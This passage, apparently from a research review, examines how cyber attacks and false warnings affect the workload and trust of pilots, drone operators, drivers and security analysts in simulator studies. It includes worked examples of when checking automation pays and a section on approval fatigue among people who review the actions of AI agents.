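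The published gaze figures also conflict with the paper's discussion. Gontar and colleagues define each share as a fraction of the time spent looking at three groups of instruments, so the shares should add up to 100 per cent. The reported means would then put about 38 per cent of gaze on the third group, the engine and system status displays, after a false warning, compared with 13 per cent on an ordinary flight. Yet Gontar and colleagues write that warnings and attacks left no attention for those displays. The fall in attention to the basic instruments may well be real, but it is unclear where the attention went after a false warning.

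### Weaknesses in the comparison

Gontar and colleagues assigned pilots to the two groups at random, but with so few pilots, the groups differed in experience and age. The attack group averaged about 6,060 flight hours and 38 years of age, while the other group averaged about 950 hours and 28 years. Experience could affect workload, trust and how pilots scan their instruments, and it is hard to say in which direction it would have shifted the results.

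The increase after a false warning does not have this problem, because the same pilots flew with and without the warning. A fixed difference between the groups also cannot explain why the warning raised workload by 13 points in one group and lowered it by 7 in the other. The evidence for the 7-point reduction is weaker, because the reduction was statistically significant only in a one-sided test, which looks for a change in one direction. The paper's other tests are two-sided, and a two-sided test here would give a p-value of about 0.10, above the usual threshold of 0.05. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence that a false warning increases workload than that a correct one reduces it.

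The order of the flights may also have made the comparison less clear. Some pilots received the warning on their first test flight and were unlikely to have forgotten the possibility of a cyber attack by their second. Pilots in the attack group also encountered the same false reading twice.

Another difficulty is the spread of the scores. The paper gives standard deviations of 3.65 for workload on ordinary flights and 5.85 for unwarned attacks. A standard deviation describes how much individual pilots differ from one another. If these figures were correct, hardly any pilot's score in one condition would overlap with a score in the other, and the test of the overall difference between the groups would have produced an F value of about 40 or more. F compares the difference between groups with the scatter among pilots, and the paper reports only 4.76. The published figures make sense if they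 are standard errors, which describe the uncertainty in an average:

Standard error = standard deviation ÷ √(number of pilots)

With 10 pilots in each group, the standard deviations would be about 11.5 and 18.5. The averages are still far apart, but some pilots under attack must have found the flight no harder than other pilots found an ordinary one.

Gontar and colleagues combined the warned and unwarned flights and found that pilots failed nine of 20 approaches under attack and three of 22 without one, a statistically significant difference (p = 0.04). They used Fisher's exact test, which assumes that observations are independent, but each pilot flew twice, and someone poor at this kind of navigation could fail both times. The unwarned flights avoid this problem because each pilot appears only once. In those flights, six of 10 pilots failed under attack and none of 11 failed without one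 (p ≈ 0.004 in the same test). The conclusion that the false reading caused failures therefore still holds, subject to the difference in experience.

The false warning's effect on decisions is much less certain. All three failures in the group that was not attacked came after the warning, but three changes in the same direction could easily be due to chance.

Pilots can fail an approach without having a high workload. Those who thought they had passed the beacon turned as the needle indicated, and a relaxed pilot who believed the needle would have made the same turn. Failure may also have raised the workload ratings, which were highest in the condition where most pilots failed.

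### Drones, student pilots and automated cars

The closest comparison for the drone operator is a doctoral dissertation, *Human Performance in Cyber-Vulnerable Highly Automated Unmanned Aerial Systems* (Stutts, 2020), which studied people with a background in aviation, video gaming or neither as they controlled several drones through a common interface. Operators took significantly longer to respond to cyber events, whatever their background. Stutts also varied task load by having operators either take a direct part in control or stay outside it, and this affected how accurately they responded. Aviators and gamers performed about equally well, and people with neither background did worse.

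These results fit the idea that cyber events are hard to diagnose, but response time is not a measure of workload. An operator may respond slowly because the problem takes effort to understand, because its first sign is hard to see, or because nobody has explained what to do. Stutts calls for more research on how to cue operators to cyber events, so a hard-to-see first sign is a serious possibility.

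Durieux, Taylor and colleagues (2025) put 30 student pilots through three simulator flights with false navigation data, then asked them about their workload (*GPS Spoofing Attacks and Pilot Responses Using a Flight Simulator Environment*). On one flight, the main display led them towards the wrong airport while the map beside it stayed correct. On another, the main display showed too high a speed and led them towards the wrong parallel runway. On the third, the airspeed reading fell to zero soon after take-off. The pilots took about 47 seconds on average to respond.

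The pilots all appeared to assume at first that a radio or navigation instrument had failed. Durieux and colleagues count confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that supports a first guess, as the most common error, and experienced pilots were no less prone to it. One analyst coded the behaviour without a validated measure, and the researchers call these observations exploratory. The first guess was reasonable because indicated airspeed in a real aircraft comes from air-pressure sensors, not GPS, so a false airspeed reading looks much more like a broken instrument than a satellite-navigation attack.

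Pilots rated their workload as relatively low, and ratings were similar across experience levels. Durieux and colleagues attribute the low ratings to the safety of a simulator. That may partly explain them, although Gontar and colleagues also used a simulator and found a large increase in workload. The students could also use the radio, and on one flight the correct map gave them an easy check, which may also have kept workload low. More importantly, every student flew only with false data, so there is no ordinary flight to compare against to measure how much workload the attacks added.

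The two studies also disagree about gaze, though they appear to agree. Durieux and colleagues found that pilots spent about 71 per cent of their gaze on the main flight display and related readings. They compare this with 60 per cent for Gontar's pilots under attack, but that figure comes from the flights with no attack. The figure for an unwarned attack was 35 per cent. The studies grouped the instruments differently, which could account for some of the gap between 71 and 35 per cent.

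Ban and Jeon tested 45 people in a simulated car that could handle all the driving. One group of 15 had no other task, another typed on a laptop, and a third typed while playing a word game. Each person then pressed a pedal in response to six messages representing attacks, such as a changed destination or a frozen screen. Mean workload was 32 with no side task, 42 with typing and 41 with both tasks. Drivers with a side task responded about 0.8 seconds later than those without one.

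The increase came from the side tasks, so it shows how busy people were when the attack began, not how much load the attack created. Ban and Jeon's statistical test also treats each of the 270 trials as if it came from a different person, which makes the difference between the groups look more certain than it is. Their abstract links attacks that affected safety to greater mental workload, but the overall workload score did not differ significantly between these and other attacks. Of the score's six scales, only effort differed significantly, averaging 33 for attacks that affected safety and 30 for the others. Testing six scales separately can easily produce one small difference by chance.

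Hagl and colleagues also gave their air traffic controllers the NASA-TLX workload questionnaire after each run, but both measured runs included attacks, so the scores cannot show how much workload an attack adds. The experiments are compatible but do not really confirm one another. Stutts found slower responses to cyber events, Ban and Jeon found that people who were already busy reported more workload, and only Gontar and colleagues compared workload with and without an attack.

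### Attacks compared with ordinary faults

Gontar and colleagues' experiment did not include a group that saw the same symptom caused by an ordinary fault. A broken beacon could in principle make the needle swing at the wrong moment, and it would look the same to a pilot. Gontar and colleagues report that the pilots did not consider a cyber attack while trying to solve the problem, so a belief that they were under attack is unlikely to explain the high workload on unwarned flights. An ordinary fault with the same symptom would probably have been about as demanding.

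Workload also rose for the pilots who received a false warning of an attack, even though they had no attack to deal with. In both cases, the pilots had something to explain and too little information to explain it. The evidence therefore supports the claim that unexplained anomalies and vague warnings add to workload, but it does not show that attacks add more than faults do.

Attacks may still be more demanding, because an operator who suspects one has more displays to doubt. Workload was lower on attack flights when pilots had been warned, which is slight evidence against this. But the warning gave them an explanation as well as a reason for suspicion, and the two effects can't be separated.

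A fairer experiment would give every pilot the same needle swing and change only what the controller says. One group would hear that the beacon may be faulty, another that it may be under attack, and a third would hear nothing. If the first two groups reported similar workload, any increase over the third would come from having something to diagnose. If the group warned of an attack reported more than the group told of a fault, suspecting an attacker would itself add to workload.

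## How workload changes reliance on automated judgements

Extra workload can either increase or reduce an operator's reliance on automation. A busy operator may check the automation less and accept more of its output, because checking takes time away from other tasks. But reading and assessing a recommendation also takes time, so the operator may instead ignore the automation.

If operators accept more of the automation's recommendations as workload rises, including wrong ones, they should repeat more of its mistakes. If they ignore the automation instead, they should respond to fewer recommendations, agree less often and lose the benefit of the correct ones. An experiment can distinguish careful operators from careless ones only if the automation is sometimes wrong, because both will agree with a correct recommendation.

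A heavy workload can make an operator rely less on one piece of automation and more on another. An operator who is too busy to check a drone's position report leaves the drone on its route. An operator who is too busy to read the detection aid's warning does the same, and so relies less on the detection aid but more on the drone's navigation. Anyone who claims that workload raises or lowers reliance therefore has to specify which piece of automation they mean.

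### When a check is worth the time

Checking less under load is sometimes the right decision. A simple rule is that a check pays when:

Chance the automation is wrong × chance the check catches the error × loss avoided > minutes the check takes × value of a minute

The value of a minute of an operator's time is the loss they expect from neglecting other work for that minute, so it rises with workload.

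Suppose, as an invented example, that each drone is valued at 100. One drone's position report has a 5 per cent chance of being wrong, and an undetected error would lose the drone. Comparing the camera with the map catches 80 per cent of errors, so a check saves 0.05 × 0.8 × 100 = 4 on average. If the check takes half a minute, it is worthwhile as long as a minute of the supervisor's time is worth less than 8. A minute would be worth 8 if looking away for a minute carried an 8 per cent chance of losing one of the other drones.

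Suppose a warning makes the operator suspicious and raises the chance of an error to 30 per cent. The half-minute check then saves 24 on average, so it is worthwhile if a minute is worth less than 48. If several drones are approaching hazard areas and a minute is worth 60, the check uses time worth 30, and the operator should still skip it. Checking would then be worthwhile only if the chance of an error exceeded 37.5 per cent.

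| Situation | Chance of error | Catch rate | Average saving from a check | Check pays while a minute is worth less than |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary flight | 5% | 80% | 4 | 8 |
| Suspected attack | 30% | 80% | 24 | 48 |
| Suspected attack, with less reliable evidence | 30% | 40% | 12 | 24 |

In the last row, the operator also has reason to doubt the information used for the check. Halving the catch rate halves the average saving.

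By this rule, a researcher can demonstrate over-reliance only by showing that the operator skipped checks that were worth making, which requires knowing what the other tasks were worth. An operator who leaves drone four alone when a minute is worth 60, and then loses the drone, has still made a sensible decision.

The rule does not account for the chance that a check gives the wrong answer and causes the operator to send a sound drone home. It also leaves out how each check helps the operator judge how far to trust the navigation later. An operator who skips every check during a busy hour gets no evidence that the navigation has become less dependable, and may go on assuming a 5 per cent error rate after an attack has raised it. An occasional check can therefore be worth more than the rule implies.

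### Complacency when tasks compete

Researchers use "complacency" to mean inadequate monitoring of automation that usually works. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) reviewed the experiments and concluded that complacency occurs when people have several tasks and the manual ones compete with the automated one for attention. It affects experts as well as novices, and simple practice does not eliminate it.

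The review also covers automation bias, in which people give an aid's advice too much weight in their decisions. This leads to omission errors, such as missing a fault because no warning sounded, and commission errors, such as acting on bad advice. Parasuraman and Manzey found that training and instructions could not prevent the bias and that it affected teams as well as individuals.

They argue that attention is central to both problems. Under the checking rule, practice might do so little because the operator's other tasks remain just as urgent, even if checking becomes quicker. Their model also includes characteristics of the person and the automation, so they do not blame workload alone.

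In *Humans and Automation* (1997), Parasuraman and Riley list workload, trust and risk among the influences on whether people use automation. They warn that these influences interact and that people differ widely, which makes it hard to predict who will use automation and when. *Teammates Instead of Tools* (Rebensky, Carmody and colleagues, 2022) summarises earlier research that found one such interaction. People generally used automation more when they trusted it, but high workload weakened this relationship, and busy people used automation even when their trust was low.

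### Overloaded and tired drone operators

Experiments with several drones give more support to the opposite effect. In *Overload and automation-dependence in a multi-UAS simulation*, Lin, Matthews and colleagues (2019) made the operators' work highly demanding. According to the research group's later summary, overload tended to make operators perform surveillance tasks less accurately and neglect more of them. It also tended to make them use the automation less, although more help would have been welcome if using it had taken no effort.

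Researchers then ran an undemanding version of the simulation to see how tiredness and boredom affect operators. They had 131 psychology students supervise four drones for two hours, with about two tasks a minute. In one task, the automation marked which tanks in a photograph it classed as hostile, and the student had 20 seconds to confirm or change its recommendation. In the other, the automation counted the green diamonds among other shapes, and the student had 30 seconds to confirm or correct the count. The automation was right 60 per cent of the time for one group and about 87 per cent for the other.

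The students noticed how good the automation was and confirmed far more recommendations from the more accurate version. They also reported less workload with it, averaging 32 on the NASA-TLX questionnaire compared with 40 in the other group. Less accurate automation evidently adds work because someone has to catch its mistakes.

On the tank task, the students accepted fewer recommendations as time went on, especially from the less accurate automation. The researchers had expected tired students to save effort by accepting more. Judging every photograph correctly would have meant accepting 60 per cent of the recommendations in one group and 87 per cent in the other. The students accepted more than that at first and less by the end. The diamond task showed no clear trend.

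One explanation the researchers suggest is that judging a recommendation is a task in itself, and tired people stop doing it. The data cannot confirm this, because the simulator recorded only whether the student's answer matched the recommendation. A student who ignored the marks, studied the tanks and happened to agree would count as depending on the automation. The students were untrained civilians, and their workload was light, so the experiment is better evidence about fatigue than about being busy.

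These results need not conflict with the findings on complacency. The students had to deal with the photograph anyway, and the recommendation was one more thing to consider, whereas an automatic navigation system keeps flying the drone if the operator does nothing. Workload may therefore increase reliance on automation that runs by itself and reduce the use of advice that somebody has to read. This conjecture fits the case of drone four, where the busy operator follows the navigation and overlooks the warning.

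### The US Army's study of aviators

Ranes, Vogl and Atchley (2025), in *The Relationship Between Trust, Control, and Automation Reliance in High-Demand Aviation Tasks*, tested 17 Army aviators at the US Army Aeromedical Research Laboratory. Sixteen were men, and the group averaged 39 years of age and nearly 2,200 flight hours. Each aviator completed four trials of about five minutes in a computer simulation, handling target tracking, resource management, communications and system monitoring at the same time.

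Automation was available for every task. Aviators could switch it on unprompted, which Ranes and colleagues call delegation, or respond to a prompt, which they call compliance. The prompt appeared when an aviator's performance on a task fell below a set level, and it offered help rather than raising an alarm. The automation was 70 per cent accurate in two of the trials and 90 per cent accurate in the other two.

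Aviators were more likely to accept a prompt when their workload was high. Their workload ratings on the simulator's sliding scale averaged 20.8 when they accepted and 15.9 when they did not. The result was significant in the main analysis (p < 0.001) and in a check designed for outcomes that vary little (p = 0.036). Acceptance did not differ significantly between tasks, but delegation did. The table shows how often the aviators switched automation on for themselves, out of 68 trials (four for each of 17 aviators).

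| Task | Trials with delegation | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Resource management | 59 | 87% |
| Target tracking | 51 | 75% |
| Communications | 25 | 37% |
| System monitoring | 24 | 35% |

Ranes and colleagues suggest that resource management and tracking are natural tasks to hand over because they need continuous attention. Aviators delegated system monitoring least, and it is the task that most resembles watching for faults. They may have preferred to watch for problems themselves, or they may have found the task easy enough to keep.

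The workload finding fits the idea that busy people accept more help, but it does not prove that workload was the cause. The researchers varied the order of the easy and hard periods within each trial, and this had no significant effect on how much the aviators used the automation. The prompts appeared only when an aviator was doing badly, and someone who is struggling has good reason both to report a high workload and to accept help.

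The automation's accuracy also had no significant effect on how much the aviators used it. Ranes and colleagues suggest that 70 per cent may have seemed good enough. A 2007 review of 20 studies by Wickens and Dixon found that automation was no better than none when its reliability fell below roughly that level. The aviators also had four tasks to perform in a five-minute trial, which may have left them too little time to notice the difference in accuracy. The drone students, who did respond to accuracy, had about an hour of training with their version of the automation, and the accuracy levels were further apart, at 60 and 87 per cent.

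Neither of two measures of the aviators' trust predicted whether they delegated a task, whether they accepted a prompt or how long they left the automation on. One questionnaire, completed before the trials, measured their general tendency to trust automation. The other, completed after each trial, measured their trust in the simulator's automation. Aviators with more general trust also tended to trust this automation more (p = 0.047). The study could easily have missed a modest relationship between trust and use, since a simple correlation among 17 people has to reach about 0.48 to be statistically significant. But all the p-values for trust and use were at least 0.38, so the data showed no sign of one.

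More use of the automation was associated with better performance, with about one more point on the task score for every extra 10 percentage points of time it was switched on. More use was not associated with lower workload, and Ranes and colleagues suggest that the aviators were still monitoring the automation while it worked. Another possibility is that they used it when they were busiest, in which case the high workload at those times could have hidden any relief it gave them when the results were averaged.

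They also found that the total time the automation was on was more strongly associated with delegation (coefficient of 0.309) than with accepted prompts (0.193). They attribute this to the aviators' sense of control. The timing of the prompts may explain part of the difference, because a prompt came only after performance had dropped, when less of the trial remained.

In this study, the aviators used the automation by handing a task over to it. They did not have to decide whether a suspicious reading was true, and the simulation did not include an attack. The results are therefore relevant to an operator who lets the navigation system fly one of several drones, but only indirectly relevant to one who must decide whether to believe an attack warning.

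### Security alerts

People who triage security alerts decide all day whether to trust an automated judgement. *Platform Environment and Cognitive Load as a Cognitive Vulnerability* (Conklin, Gao and North, 2026) quotes a 2023 report by the security company Vectra AI, according to which the average team receives 4,484 alerts a day. Teams cannot deal with 67 per cent of them and say that 83 per cent are false. Checking every alert for just half a minute would take about 37 hours of work a day. Vectra AI has a commercial interest in the problem, so its figures are better as an indication of scale than as a measurement.

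Conklin and colleagues cite research by Alahmadi and others in which analysts learned to ignore kinds of alert that harmless local activity usually explained. This is consistent with the checking rule as long as the chance of a real attack behind those alerts stays low. But analysts who no longer open them will not find out if that chance rises. Some operators go further and switch the warnings off.

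Conklin and colleagues report that between 85 and 99.4 per cent of alarms in clinical settings are invalid, and that staff respond measurably more slowly to real events as a result. But a nurse may also be slow because another patient needs attention, so outside the laboratory it is hard to tell distrust of alarms from overload.

Their own paper is a design proposal and contains no data from human participants. It concerns a submarine sailor who operates the combat system and also watches a cybersecurity display covering nearly a thousand pieces of equipment. Evidence of a serious intrusion may appear in the same list as a notice about old printer software, and some alerts never clear. The proposed system would estimate the sailor's workload from information the submarine already records, such as its depth and the number of nearby vessels. When the estimate was high, the system would handle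 more of the low-value alerts itself.

Conklin and colleagues' central claim is that such information predicts how well a person reviews alerts, but they call this a hypothesis, not a result. They also acknowledge that their design could cause over-reliance. A sailor who gets used to the system handling most alerts during busy periods may start approving its decisions without examining them.

Conklin and colleagues describe a 2025 study by Singh and others of analysts using language models in a working security centre. The analysts used the models mainly to make sense of alerts and gather context, and seldom to make the final decision.

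### Approving the actions of AI agents

A person who supervises a software agent may have to approve its actions one at a time. Rebensky and colleagues' drone research distinguishes two arrangements that also apply here. Under consent, the agent proposes an answer and the person confirms or changes it. Under veto, the agent acts, and the person can change the result afterwards. Under veto, a busy person can rely on the agent by doing nothing. Consent requires at least a click, but if the proposed answer is already selected, agreeing is the quickest way to get back to other work.

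Approval fatigue is the tendency to approve requests with less and less scrutiny as they accumulate. The approval rate alone is a poor measure of it. If an agent makes 100 requests, two of them harmful, a careful reviewer who catches 80 per cent of harmful requests and wrongly rejects none would approve 98.4 requests on average. A reviewer who approved everything without reading would approve 100, but would let through five times as many harmful requests.

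Careful review would also take 50 minutes of the afternoon, at half a minute per request. If a harmful action does 100 units of harm, each check prevents 0.02 × 0.8 × 100 = 1.6 units on average, so checking every request is worthwhile only if a minute of the reviewer's time is worth less than 3.2 units. A reviewer with more valuable work to do would be right to skip most of the checks, unless some requests were clearly riskier than others. Skipping them also removes a chance to notice that an attacker has misled the agent.

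To measure approval fatigue, researchers would need to plant known harmful requests throughout a session and vary the reviewer's other workload. If reviewers missed more of these requests late in the session when their other workload had not changed, fatigue would be a plausible cause. If they missed more only when they had other work, the competing tasks would be the more likely cause, and some of the misses might reflect a sensible use of their time.

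## How failures and attacks change trust in the automation

Even operators who skip most checks will notice some failures, and each one can change how much they trust the automation. Trust usually falls quickly after a failure and takes longer to recover. An attack complicates this because it can affect several components at once and happen again after a repair.

### Trust from one trial to the next

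In 1992, John Lee and Neville Moray published an experiment in which people ran a simulated orange-juice pasteurisation plant. Participants could control each of the plant's two pumps and its heater by hand or leave it to the automation. Yang, Schemanske and Searle (2021) recount in *Toward quantifying trust dynamics* that each person completed 60 trials over three days and rated their trust from 1 to 10 after every trial. On trials 26 and 40, a pump failed to respond accurately. Trust rose slightly while the pump was reliable and dropped sharply after each fault.

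Lee and Moray fitted an equation to the ratings. Raeth and Reising (1998), in *Building the LEM2\*R3 Model of Pilot Trust and Dynamic Workload Allocation*, give its coefficients, which multiply out to:

T(t) = 0.570 T(t−1) + 0.062 P(t) − 0.013 P(t−1) − 0.740 F(t) + 0.296 F(t−1) + a(t)

- T(t) is trust after the current trial, and T(t−1) is trust after the previous one.
- P is the plant's performance from 0 to 100, based on how much it produced from what went in.
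- F is the size of the fault. It is 0 when there is no fault, and 1, 2, 3 or 4 when the pump departs from its setting by an average of 15, 20, 30 or 35 per cent.
- a(t) is random variation.

Suppose performance has been steady at 80 for a long time, which gives a trust level of 9.11. A pump then develops a fault of size 3 that lasts for one trial and reduces performance to 70. Without the random variation, the equation gives these results:

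| Trial | Fault size | Performance | Calculation | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the fault | 0 | 80 | steady | 9.11 |
| During the fault | 3 | 70 | 5.19 + 4.34 − 1.04 − 2.22 | 6.27 |
| One trial later | 0 | 80 | 3.57 + 4.96 − 0.91 + 0.89 | 8.51 |
| Two trials later | 0 | 80 | 4.85 + 4.96 − 1.04 | 8.77 |
| Three trials later | 0 | 80 | 5.00 + 4.96 − 1.04 | 8.92 |
| Four trials later | 0 | 80 | 5.08 + 4.96 − 1.04 | 9.00 |

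Trust falls by 2.84 points in one trial. The fault itself accounts for 2.22 points and the lower performance for the other 0.62. Trust recovers most of this loss on the next trial, then 43 per cent of the remaining loss on each trial after that. If the fault continued and performance stayed at 70, trust would keep falling and settle at about 4.9.

The equation goes back only one trial, but older failures still matter because they affected the trust that carries over. Raeth and Reising report that including earlier trials did not improve the fit. Lee (1992), in *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation*, also found that the effects of a fault spread over several trials.

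These numbers describe one simulated plant and would not transfer to a drone. Anyone using the equation elsewhere would also have to define performance and faults for the new task. If performance stays at 100, the equation predicts trust of 11.4 on a scale that stops at 10. Rodriguez Rodriguez, Bustamante Orellana and colleagues (2023) point out in *A review of mathematical models of human trust in automation* that the equation does not explain why trust should be a simple sum of these terms.

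The equation also has no term for the cause of a failure, so under it a worn pump and a sabotaged one would lower trust by the same amount if they had the same effect on the plant.

Newer models are designed to estimate trust without interrupting the operator to ask. Rindfuss and colleagues combined physiological measurements with eye tracking and button presses, and their model predicted about 64 per cent of the variation in trust ratings on trials not used to build it. Those trials came from the same 12 people, so the result does not show how well the model would work for other people.

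### Trust in the automation and trust in oneself

Lower trust does not necessarily make an operator switch to manual control. Lee's thesis reports that, in the second of four experiments with the pasteurisation plant, trust, self-confidence and each person's general bias towards automatic or manual control together accounted for between 61 and 87 per cent of the variation in how much people used the three automatic controllers. Someone who doubts the automation may still leave it on if they doubt their own skill more. That may help to explain why trust alone did not predict use among the 17 Army aviators.

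A failure can also reduce operators' self-confidence. Kelly, Boardman and colleagues (2003) reviewed this research for Europe's air traffic agency in *Guidelines for Trust in Future ATM Systems*. They conclude that faults reliably reduce trust, but that the effect on self-confidence depends on how easily operators can distinguish their own influence on the system from the automation's. For example, a drone operator who sees the wrong landscape may lose trust in the drone if they suspect a navigation error, or confidence in themselves if they assume they misread the picture.

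In Lee's fourth experiment, operators looked more often at automation they did not trust. A failure can therefore add to workload even after it ends, because the operator keeps checking the automation.

### Why some failures do more damage

The same failure can reduce trust more or less depending on the outcome. Yang and colleagues showed 75 people a series of pictures, then asked them 40 times which of two pictures they had seen before. After making a first choice, each person got advice from a computer that was right 70, 80 or 90 per cent of the time. They then made a final choice, found out whether it was correct and rated their trust in the computer.

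Wrong advice lowered trust more than correct advice raised it. It lowered trust most when the final answer was also wrong. Correct advice raised trust more when the person's own first choice had been wrong.

Some of the change in trust depends on whether the person followed the computer's bad advice, even though the advice is equally bad either way. A drone operator who spots the warehouses in time may regain trust quite quickly after a false position report. If the drone had been lost, the same report might have ended the operator's trust in the navigation, although the navigation was no worse.

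The size of an error also affects trust, though perhaps not in the same way in every field. Kelly and colleagues cite process-control research in which trust fell further as faults grew. They contrast it with a study in which medical staff doubted a decision aid only when its errors were large. If operators generally respond like the medical staff, a slowly drifting sensor could do a lot of harm before anyone trusts it less.

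In an experiment that Kelly and colleagues summarise, people took longer to switch automation back on after a failure when the situation was more dangerous. The delay is sensible if a second failure would have serious consequences, but it also leaves people without the automation when its help may be most useful.

Raeth and Reising adapted Lee and Moray's trust equation to fighter pilots by replacing the previous trial with a weighted average of past events. They assumed that experienced pilots give older events more weight. In a simulated mission with seven faults, the experienced pilot's trust fell to 19 per cent of its maximum and the inexperienced pilot's fell to 14 per cent, but the experienced pilot took longer to return to 90 per cent. These figures follow from the model's assumptions, not from measurements of pilots. They illustrate a plausible trade-off, since people who give older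 events more weight may react less to one failure but take longer to trust a system that is working again.

### From one component to the others

When navigation fails on one of six drones, the operator may also lose trust in that drone's camera or in the navigation of the other five. Researchers call trust component-specific when people judge each part separately, and system-wide when they judge the parts together. In the pull-down effect, one unreliable component lowers trust in others that are working properly.

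Muir and Moray (1996) tested for this in another process-control simulation. According to Kelly and colleagues, participants whose pump had a poor display also lost trust in its controls, even though the controls worked well. The distrust did not spread to similar but independent systems, so participants apparently judged each physical pump as a whole.

Later laboratory research led psychologists to expect a wider pull-down effect. Joseph Lyons of the US Air Force Research Laboratory and his colleagues tested whether it would appear among people with operational experience. Dolan (2024) describes their experiment in *Study on fighter pilots and drone swarms sheds light on the dynamics*. Thirteen experienced fighter pilots, some of them retired, each flew six missions in a realistic cockpit simulator. On every mission they supervised four drones, reported any odd behaviour and chose one drone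 to strike a ground target. Four missions included an unreliable drone, and in the other two all the drones worked perfectly.

The pilots trusted the unreliable drone less, but their trust in the others did not fall significantly. They could tell which drones were reliable and judged each one separately. Giving the drones different names and suggesting that they had different capabilities had no significant effect. Lyons told Dolan that the missions may not have given the pilots enough reason to care about those differences.

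The unreliable drone also increased the pilots' workload, and pilots reported less workload with drones they trusted more. An unreliable drone both lowers trust and creates extra work, so this doesn't show that trust itself reduces workload.

Lyons stressed that the sample was small and that other researchers need to repeat the study. With one comparison per pilot, a sample of 13 has an 80 per cent chance of detecting an effect of about 0.85 standard deviations, which is large, and a lower chance of detecting a smaller one. The repeated missions raise that chance, but the experiment could still have missed a moderate pull-down effect. It also had no inexperienced group, so it can't show that experience enabled the pilots to tell good drones from bad. The task itself may have helped them, because it required them to watch each drone for errors.

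### When distrust should spread

The pilots' approach is right if the drones fail independently, but it could be badly wrong if they share software or a signal, or if one attacker targets several of them.

Suppose, as an invented example, that each drone's position is normally wrong 1 per cent of the time. One drone then reports a false position. The operator thinks there is an 80 per cent chance that the cause affects only that drone. There is a 20 per cent chance that the whole fleet shares the cause, in which case each of the other drones is wrong 90 per cent of the time. For any one of the others, the chance of a false position is now:

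0.8 × 0.01 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.188

The chance has risen from 1 per cent to about 19 per cent, although none of the other drones has done anything unusual. The operator is justified in trusting them somewhat less, and should check them if doing so takes little effort.

A shared cause also makes agreement between sensors less reassuring. If two sensors are independent and each is wrong 1 per cent of the time, both are wrong in 0.01 × 0.01 of cases, or once in 10,000. Now add a 5 per cent chance that one attacker controls both and makes them show the same false value:

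0.05 + 0.95 × 0.0001 ≈ 0.0501

A joint error is now about 500 times likelier. The table compares how much the second sensor helps in each case.

| | Chance that one sensor is wrong | Chance that two agreeing sensors are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Independent faults only | 1% | about 0.01% |
| With a 5% chance that an attacker controls both | about 6% | about 5% |

Agreement between two sensors reduces the chance of error about a hundredfold when there is no attacker, but only by about a seventh when there is one. A third sensor under the attacker's control would hardly help.

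A camera that the attacker can't reach would help much more. If it is also wrong 1 per cent of the time and agrees with the two sensors, the chance that all three are wrong is only about 1 in 1,800, even if the camera's errors always matched the attacker's false value. Operators who suspect an attack should therefore ask what their sources have in common before they count how many agree.

The shared cause can also be accidental. On Qantas flight 72, it was reasonable for the pilots to doubt everything that depended on the faulty sensor unit and to keep trusting the other instruments.

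These results depend heavily on the 5 per cent. If the chance of an attack on both sensors were 1 in 100,000, a joint error would be only about 10 per cent more likely than with independent faults alone. An operator who distrusted every matching pair of readings on an ordinary day would waste a lot of time.

### A ransom demand in an automated car

An attack may also reveal a weakness in one part of a system without affecting the rest. Payre, Perelló-March and Birrell (2023), in *Under pressure*, tested how drivers respond to this. Of the 38 people recruited, one withdrew with simulator sickness and 37 each made three 12-minute trips in a driving simulator. They started each trip in a city and switched on the automation on a motorway. The car could then steer, control its speed and overtake while they worked on a word-search puzzle. They could take control at any time, but the car never prompted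 them to.

One trip was normal. On another, there was a silent failure: the car overtook without showing any turn signals on its displays. On the remaining trip, a ransom demand for £200 in Bitcoin appeared on the central screen as the car began to overtake. The message included the driver's name and a claim that their personal data had been encrypted. Neither event affected the car's driving.

Nobody took control at the corresponding point on the normal trip. The table shows what drivers did in the 60 seconds after the silent failure and after the ransom demand. The simulator lost some data, so driving records exist for 32 people after the failure and 33 after the demand.

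| | Silent failure | Ransom demand | Significant difference? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drivers who took control | 6 | 9 | No |
| Average time in control, for those who took it | 19 seconds | 32 seconds | No |
| Drivers who went back to the puzzle | 32 | 24 | Yes (p = 0.017) |

After each trip, the drivers also completed a questionnaire about their trust in the car in that situation. Their ratings did not differ significantly between the three trips (p = 0.418). Their scores on a broader questionnaire about trust in automation did not change significantly between the start and end of the experiment.

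The paper's abstract makes the results sound stronger than they are. In it, Payre and colleagues report that drivers took control more often after the ransom demand than after the silent failure, but do not mention that the difference was not significant. They also report that "objective trust" decreased, by which they mean behaviour such as taking control or abandoning the puzzle. That claim has some support, since nobody took control on the normal trip, but the drivers' own ratings do not show a general loss of trust.

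Payre and colleagues found that drivers who took control gave lower trust ratings than drivers who did not. In their discussion, they go further and write that trust ratings dropped after both failures. But the drivers who took control may have trusted the car less to begin with, which could be why they took control.

The silent failure is especially hard to interpret, because only one of the six drivers who took control afterwards had noticed the missing signals. Payre and colleagues suggest that most of these drivers took over because they were uneasy about the driving situation, not because of the screen failure alone. The ransom demand was hard to miss, but some drivers may have left the car in control because they were busy reading it.

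Drivers who did not return to the puzzle after the ransom demand may have distrusted the car and started watching the road. Payre and colleagues therefore propose willingness to do another task as a measure of trust. But a driver might also abandon the puzzle because they were curious about the message or wanted to work out whether their data was safe.

One driver took control while the car was driving well and crashed about four seconds after the ransom demand appeared. Drivers who took control also steered less steadily than the automation did. It is unclear how much of this was due to the attack, because the experiment did not measure how the same drivers took over on an ordinary trip.

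About 73 per cent of drivers left the car in control after the ransom demand. Payre and colleagues conclude that drivers distinguish between a car's connected features and its ability to drive. They also say that drivers will take over if the automation itself fails, but they didn't test that. Their drivers had little way of knowing whether the connected features were separate from the driving system. In a real car, someone who can put a message on the screen might have access to other systems. Whether drivers should also distrust the steering depends on how the manufacturer connected these systems.

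### Blaming a fault or an attacker

Payre and colleagues' experiment can't show whether an attack damages trust more than a malfunction does, because the ransom demand was both malicious and conspicuous and the missing signals were neither. None of the experiments described here gave people the same symptom with different stated causes, which would have isolated the effect of blaming an attacker. Gontar and colleagues came closest. Their attack warning did not significantly change pilots' trust, but they did not tell any pilots that the cause was an ordinary fault.

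The cause of a problem can also affect trust. *Predicting Trust Dynamics with Dynamic SEM in Human-AI Cooperation* (2024) summarises a study by Luo in which automated vehicles performed worse for internal reasons, such as a sensor failure, or external ones, such as roadworks and traffic. The internal causes affected trust more. This makes sense because a failed sensor, unlike a traffic jam, is evidence about the vehicle itself.

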